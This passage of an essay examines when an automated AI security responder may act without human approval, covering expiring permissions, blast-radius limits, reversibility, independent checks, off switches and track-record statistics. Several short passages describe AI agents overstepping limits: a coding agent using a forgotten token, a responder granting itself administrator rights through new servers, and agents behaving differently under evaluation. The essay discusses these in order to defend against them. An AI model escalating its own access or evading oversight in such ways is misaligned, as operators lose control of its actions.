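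When a security system replaces a server, the record of the incident includes the old server. Crowell & Moring describe a proposed clause for US government purchases of AI that would require contractors to keep logs, forensic images and other traces for at least 90 days after an incident involving government data. A contractor could breach this clause if its security system wiped the old server soon after such an incident without copying it first.

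Many organisations haven't written down what their AI may do. In Bromiley's SANS survey, 41% used generative AI for security work under a strict policy, while 39% used it informally with no policy. In an article for SANS, Lenny Zeltser, who teaches security leadership, proposes a simple remedy called the Security Autonomy Matrix, which is also the source of the five levels and five classes of action used earlier. The matrix is a table with one row for each kind of work in which a mistake by the AI would be costly or hard to reverse. Each row records five decisions. Here is a row for the shop.

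| Decision | Blocking outside addresses that the web server contacts |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Reading logs: L4. Adding a one-hour denial for a single address: L3, up to five addresses a night. Removing any other rule: L2 |
| Accountable person | The head of operations, by name, with a named deputy |
| Gate | The system pages the analyst at every block, and the analyst can lift it. A sixth address needs approval |
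| Residual risk | A block may hit a supplier missing from the protected list. A trial order with a card payment limits how long that lasts |
| Re-evaluation | After one wrong block of a business connection, or a new version of the detector or model. Otherwise the permission ends at 10:00 on Wednesday 31 March 2027 |

Organisations are most likely to leave out the last line. Zeltser argues that an agent earns autonomy through its track record, so organisations should reconsider that autonomy after a significant change of model, because the agent built its record with the previous one. The expiry date also covers gradual changes that nobody thought to list. By March the shop may have a new payment company, and the head of operations may have left.

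Setting the permission to expire on a Wednesday morning means that people are at work to renew it or take over. If it expired at midnight, the system would have no authority to act against an intruder who arrived at 02:00.

Writing limits in a table doesn't enforce them, as PocketOS found with the written rules it had given its coding agent. The shop has to set the row's limits on the responder's firewall account, so that the firewall refuses a sixth address and stops accepting rules from the responder after 31 March. Replacing the web server needs a separate row. If nobody is willing to sign that row, the shop shouldn't turn on automatic replacement.

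## When it is defensible to let the system act alone

The head of operations becomes accountable for an automatic action by signing its row in the shop's table, but the action may still be unwise to automate. Eight conditions help the shop decide whether to automate it. If the action fails one, the shop can often reduce its scope or duration until it passes.

### Waiting has to cost more than a mistake

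An action meets this condition if the alert clears the threshold given in the argument from speed. The estimated harm of waiting is mostly guesswork, so the shop should also repeat the test with a tenth of that estimate. Isolating a laptop on a well-supported alert still passes easily at the lower figure, but shutting down the payment gateway requires near certainty.

This condition keeps the system from shutting down a business to stop an intruder who would have done little before morning. A good test is to imagine the same alert at three in the afternoon. If an analyst would respond within two minutes, waiting does little harm, so the business could let the system act alone only during hours when analysts respond slowly.

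### Evidence from separate sources

Requiring several signals protects against false alerts only if the signals err independently. In the base-rate example, a second detector raised the probability that an alert was real from 1% to 47%. If a tenth of the 1,000 false alerts came from large backups, and the second detector also always mistook these for data theft, it would confirm those 100 alerts and 1% of the other 900. That makes 109 false alerts alongside about 9 real ones, so the probability would be about 8% instead of 47%.

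Alerts from two programs that read the same log are much weaker evidence than the mix of sources that Microsoft's attack disruption uses, because one forged line could trigger both. The organization should check whether a single event, broken sensor or false entry could have produced all the evidence. It should also not count any alert that arrives after the system's first action as confirmation, because the action may have caused the alert.

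### A limit on the damage

A business can test how much damage the system could do by assuming that every alert in one night is false and that the system acts on all of them. If the owner couldn't accept the result, the limits on what the system may do alone are too loose.

Microsoft's software can isolate an employee's workstation completely, but for critical servers, such as those that check everyone's logins, Microsoft offers a narrower containment meant to keep them running. According to trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview*, this containment blocks only particular ports and directions of traffic.

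An expiry time removes a block that everyone has forgotten, but not if the system keeps renewing it. A blocked program usually keeps trying to connect whether or not it is hostile, so continued attempts don't confirm the original alert. Suppose each wrong block costs a shop $2,000 an hour and the system may block up to five addresses. One-hour blocks cost at most $10,000, but if the system can renew them for eight hours, from 02:00 until 10:00, they could cost $80,000. The shop therefore needs a limit on renewals, after which only a person can extend the block.

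A protected list stops the system from blocking essential traffic. Each entry should cover one connection, such as the web server reaching the card-payment company on port 443, rather than all traffic to and from the company's address. The responder should be able to read the list but not change it. Microsoft advises customers against such exemptions in *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption*, because they can weaken the protection. That is a fair warning about long lists, but a shop that lists nothing could have its card payments blocked if the detector mistakes the payment company for an intruder.

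A rate limit caps how many actions the system can take in a period. If a limit of five a night resets at midnight, the system can block five addresses at 23:59 and five more at 00:01. A rolling limit avoids this by counting the actions in the previous 12 hours.

A staged rollout applies a change to a small part of the business first. When the shop has a clean web server ready, it can admit 5% of customers and show the others a notice that the shop is closed. At 300 orders a minute, a server that loses every order would lose 150 in ten minutes instead of 3,000. Staging also suits new versions of the responder. Microsoft says it validates new detectors before release and then deploys them in stages.

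These settings would suit the example network:

| Setting | Value at the shop | At the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry of a block on an outside address | One hour, renewable three times | The firewall deletes the rule unless a person extends it |
| Protected list | The four business connections, the link to the card-payment company, and the services administrators need to log in | The firewall refuses the rule |
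| New blocks on outside addresses | Five in any 12 hours | The analyst has to approve a sixth |
| Changes to internal rules | One at a time | The next change waits until the trial order succeeds |
| New web servers | Two in any 12 hours | The system leaves the old server isolated and calls someone |
| Customers on a new web server | 5% for ten minutes, half for ten minutes, then all | If orders fail, everyone sees the notice again |
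| New version of the detector or model | Two weeks of recording what it would do | The old version keeps the permission |

### What it means to undo an action

In work on database transactions, Gray (1981) called an action "protected" if the system must be able to undo it, and "real" if nobody can undo it. Changing a firewall rule looks like a protected action, but if the change causes a customer's order to fail, restoring the rule does not undo that failure.

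Definitions of reversibility from planning research tend to miss the harm an action does before it is undone. According to *POLAR* (2026), planners traditionally call an action reversible if some series of further actions restores the earlier state. *Revisable by Design* (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents, with an inverse action that cancels the original one. Under either definition, a firewall block is reversible because deleting the rule restores the earlier rule list, even though this doesn't recover a customer's order that failed during the block.

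*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three requirements for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state must exist, the system must be able to write that state back without another person's help, and nobody outside may have seen the changed state or acted on it. A block that turns customers away fails the last requirement. But almost any response to an intrusion affects somebody, so a practical definition has to allow for a little harm.

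For a security response, an action is reversible if all of the following are true:

- A complete record of the earlier configuration exists before the action starts.
- The system or the person on duty can restore that configuration using access that the action can't cut off.
- Restoring it keeps the legitimate changes that other people have made since.
- The harm done before the restoration stays within a limit that the owner accepted beforehand.

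That harm is

H = f + h × (n + u)

where f is the harm done immediately, h is the harm per minute, n is the number of minutes until somebody or something notices the mistake, and u is the number of minutes it takes to undo it.

Suppose the shop's system wrongly cuts the web server off from the application server at 02:00, so h is 300 orders a minute. With an automatic trial order and a two-minute timer, the shop loses 600 orders. If nobody notices until staff arrive at 08:00, it loses 108,000. The rollback takes a second in both cases. If the system instead opens a path and an outsider copies the customer database, nearly all the harm is in f, so a fast rollback prevents very little of it.

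People can take a long time to notice a failure, as they did at Optus, where ordinary calls went through by another route while emergency calls failed, according to RNZ. Optus could repair its network but could not undo the failed calls, which Michael West Media's *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* (2025) links to two deaths. Chisholm, a government official, puts the number at three in *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*.

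An undo can also destroy other people's work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file, someone else edited it afterward, and the researchers restored the saved copy, which erased the later edit in all eight cases. Merging the versions preserved the later edit when it was in a different paragraph, and left the file unchanged when both edits were on the same line. The files were small and artificial, but firewall rule lists have the same weakness. If the responder restores the whole list it saved at 02:00, it deletes a rule that an engineer added at 02:01. The responder should remove only its own rule, or the firewall should block other changes until the test is over.

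Most AI agents can't undo much. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, found that rollback was their rarest capability, and that even fewer could reverse effects outside the agent. *POLAR* describes an exception called STRATUS, which repairs cloud systems in small steps. A separate undo agent lists each action, and a severity score determines whether to keep or reverse each step. At the shop, that score would have to include lost orders, or the system might keep a step that closed the business.

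### Checks before and after

The check has to be separate from the responder because a check that shares the responder's mistake won't catch it, as happened with CrowdStrike's faulty file. A different program should compare the planned change with the protected list, using the admissibility condition for firewall rules. TechRadar's opinion piece recommends that the plan include rollback instructions. After the change, the program should test the shop from outside, as a customer would. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest using several independent monitors to compare an agent's reports with the system's logs.

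The system also has to act on a failed check. At Optus, alerts reached a network operations centre, but staff attributed them to the upgrade, according to AAP. If the shop's trial order fails, the firewall should restore the old rules without waiting for someone to interpret the failure.

The shop can test the check by causing a harmless fault. Once a month, an engineer could install a rule that blocks a test payment. If the rule is still there after two minutes, the check doesn't work.

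### Permissions and the off switch

A responder that can widen its own permissions isn't bound by any of the other limits. PocketOS's coding agent got past its intended limits by using a forgotten token. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend prohibiting agents from changing their own privileges, and from passing privileges to other agents without an expiry time and a record. They also warn against checking permissions only when a system starts, because an attacker can exploit outdated permissions.

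Indirect ways for the responder to gain permissions are harder to block. At the shop, a responder that can build servers may also be able to set each new server's permissions. It could build one with administrator rights and run commands there without changing its own account. Engineers should lock the permissions of replacement servers in advance and deny the responder access to any infrastructure-as-code file that defines its own account.

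A person must be able to stop the system through a path the system doesn't control. Otherwise, a series of wrong actions could lock out the people trying to stop it. The shop's responder can replace passwords, so the administrators need an account whose password it can't change. They also need a way to reach the firewall that doesn't depend on the firewall's rules, such as a cable to its control port. To test this, the shop could let the responder isolate the administrators' machine on a quiet morning and time how long someone takes to switch the responder off.

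Stopping the system should prevent new actions but leave existing blocks in place until they expire. Removing every block at once would readmit any real intruder the system had blocked. Stopping a server replacement halfway is more complicated, so each step should leave the shop stable until a person arrives.

### If the model is unavailable

A responder that depends on a language model can fail if the provider has an outage or the model refuses to process the evidence, as Hugging Face's investigators found. SANS recommends approving and preparing a substitute model beforehand, since arranging computing capacity can take weeks. It advises small teams to rent capacity and connect it through software that works with any model. It also recommends checking the substitute for hidden behaviour before relying on it, which the team in the July incident hadn't done.

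If the shop's model doesn't answer within 30 seconds, containment can fall back on a much simpler fixed template that blocks the suspicious address and pages the analyst. The template should run on equipment that the same outage can't affect.

The last fallback is people, whose skills may fade if software does the work for years. CISA and its partners warn of this in their guidance on industrial systems, and recommend deciding in advance how badly an AI system must perform before the organisation returns to other methods. The shop could switch off the responder every three months and have staff contain a simulated intruder by hand. If they take twice as long in September as in March, the fallback is getting worse.

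### How a system earns permission

The Five Eyes guidance recommends increasing an agent's autonomy in phases and reducing it after failures. The shop could do this in three stages.

For the first few months, the system only records the blocks it would have installed. Other software tests each block against recorded traffic and counts the business connections it would have cut. This finds many mistakes without disrupting customers, but a recording can't show how an intruder or the shop's own servers would have reacted to a real block.

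The system then proposes blocks and an analyst approves them. For some of the alerts, the analyst should choose a response before seeing the proposal. Otherwise automation bias will make the analyst and the system appear to agree more than they do.

Finally, the organization lets the system take one kind of action alone, within tight limits. Each kind of action needs its own track record, because success at blocking outside addresses is little evidence that the system can safely isolate servers.

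The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents built on language models may behave differently during an evaluation than in real use. An organization can reduce this risk by giving the model the same instructions at every stage of the rollout. The model would issue the same commands throughout, and a separate program would discard them, hold them for approval or carry them out, depending on the stage.

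### What 300 clean actions prove

Suppose the system has taken n independent actions and none was wrong. If its true error rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues gave this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. After 300 actions without an error, the shop can say only that the error rate is probably below about 1%. One wrong action among the 300 would raise that bound to about 1.6%.

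| Clean actions | Upper bound on the error rate | Time needed at two actions a week |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 7 months |
| 300 | 1% | Almost 3 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Almost 29 years |

Whether a 1% error rate is acceptable depends on the action. If wrongly isolating a laptop costs $200, that rate costs an average of $2 per isolation. At the payment gateway, where a mistake costs $500,000, the average is $5,000 per action. Rare actions are a bigger problem because their error rates are hard to measure. A shop that replaces its web server twice a year would need 150 years to record 300 replacements. Rehearsals on a copy of the network can provide some of the missing evidence, but they can't include everything that goes wrong on a live network.

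The rule requires independent events and a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* explains. If the 300 blocks came from only 12 incidents, and the system made one judgement in each, the shop has 12 trials and the upper bound is about 22%. A wrong block that nobody noticed also counts as clean, which makes the record look better than it is.

A model update breaks the second assumption, because the old version took the 300 actions and the new one may have a different error rate. The shop can replay the old alerts through the new version and compare its decisions with the original ones. Matching on all 300 would be reassuring, but the versions may still differ on an alert the shop has never recorded.

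An adaptive attacker makes a clean record weaker evidence of reliability, because the attacker chooses the cases the system sees. Suppose the system misreads only one kind of log entry, which appears once in 10,000 alerts. Its record will probably be clean after 300 actions. An attacker who discovers the weakness can produce that entry every time, and the error rate during the attack will be close to 100%. A clean record from normal operation therefore supports letting the system act alone only if the other limits would keep the damage acceptable when the system is wrong about everything.

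### Verdicts on seven actions

The verdicts below assume that the shop has met the conditions on permissions, the off switch and a fallback.

| Action | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | Alone, up to ten an hour | Waiting can be expensive, and a mistake interrupts one person |
| Block an outside address for an hour | Alone, within the settings above | The harm is usually small and the block ends by itself |
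| Cut the web server off from the application server | Ask first, then act after ten minutes without an answer | It stops every order, but the intruder may be close to the database |
| Open a new path | Never alone | A mistake can let an intruder in, and nobody can take back copied data |
| Replace a web server | Build and test alone, but ask before admitting customers or wiping the old server | A new server harms nobody until customers or intruders can reach it |
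| Restore a database | Prepare a copy alone, but ask before using it | The wrong moment can discard thousands of good orders |
| Change rules in a factory or hospital | Never alone where the traffic controls equipment or supports care | A short interruption can injure someone |

Isolating a laptop is the easiest automatic action to defend because its user can wait and, in Microsoft's product, staff can release the device from a central page. An organization should still exempt from automatic isolation the laptops that its on-call staff use to fix a bad response.

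The ban on opening paths causes a problem for replacement, because the firewall refuses connections from a new server's address. An engineer can solve this by writing the rules for a spare address, such as 10.0.1.11, before any incident. The responder can then build the new server at that address without needing permission to open a path.

### The closest calls

Waghmare and Sufi's default policy conflicts with the verdict that the system may block an outside address without approval. The policy requires a person's approval for every change to access or availability, which on a plain reading includes every firewall block. There is a good argument for this, since a rollback can't give people back the time they spent without access. But the harm from a one-hour block depends mostly on who needs the address. If the protected list covers the shop's suppliers, a mistaken block usually stops one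 program from reaching one site until the block expires. The case for acting alone is weaker for addresses that try to reach the shop, because thousands of customers may share one. The system should block such an address without approval only if recent records show no customers using it.

Cutting the path to the application server is harder to judge. Suppose the shop loses $600 for each minute it can't take orders and the analyst needs 30 minutes to respond, so a wrong cut costs $18,000. Suppose also that a real intruder has a 20% chance of reaching the database in that time, which would cost $500,000. Waiting for the analyst then costs $100,000 on average when the alert is real. On these figures, the system should cut the path without waiting even ten minutes if the probability that the alert is real is above 18,000 / 118,000, or about 15%.

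An attacker could use the permission to close the shop, which is the best reason to ask for approval anyway. Someone who can produce convincing alerts and keep the analyst's phone busy could close it every night, and the false alerts would make the 15% threshold meaningless. Waiting ten minutes and calling a second person would make this harder, but would also give a fast intruder more time. If a language model chose the action, both readings of the Five Eyes guidance would probably require approval, no matter how long nobody answered. The shop should therefore give this permission to a fixed script that requires evidence from two separate sources.

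The usual test, a trial order, doesn't work here either, because the action stops orders on purpose. A rollback timer that depends on that test would undo the cut. The script should instead check that the web server can no longer reach the application server and that the administrators still can. It should keep calling until somebody decides how long the shop stays closed.

There is also a good case for letting the system move customers to a new web server without approval. Once the old server is isolated, the shop is closed and loses 300 orders a minute while it waits for approval. A faulty new server can hardly make that worse, especially if only 5% of customers reach it at first. But if the flaw is still open, the new server gives the intruder another way in and a new password to read. The shop could reasonably drop the approval step when the system has repeated the intruder's original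 request against the new server and the request has failed.

### Factories and hospitals

Blocking traffic is usually the cautious choice in an office network, but it may be dangerous in a factory. A controller that loses contact with its operators may keep a valve where the last command left it while pressure continues to rise.

Suppose a detector in a hospital flags a server that sends alarms from bedside monitors to nurses' phones. The responder blocks the server, a test fails, and the firewall restores the old rules after two minutes. That would be a good result at the shop, but if a patient's heart stopped during those two minutes, the alarm might arrive too late. The hospital can't set an acceptable limit for that harm, so the block isn't reversible, however quickly the firewall removes it.

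Waiting can also hurt patients. If ransomware reaches the alarm server, it could stop every alarm for days. This risk is the best argument for automatic response in a hospital, but it mostly supports acting earlier and on systems further from the patients. The hospital can let software isolate office laptops, as the shop does. It might also let software close the connection between the offices and the wards, if staff have tested this and found that the wards can work without the office network. A test may reveal a dependency, such as a bedside system that gets patients' names from an office server.

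CISA and its partners recommend testing AI for industrial systems on test equipment, then on realistic systems outside production, including real hardware, before any live trial. They also want existing safety procedures to cover how staff bypass or replace a failed AI system. These steps would make an automatic responder safer, but a person should still be the one to cut connections at the innermost firewalls. That person should first warn the ward or control room, so that staff can watch the patients or machinery while the connection is down.
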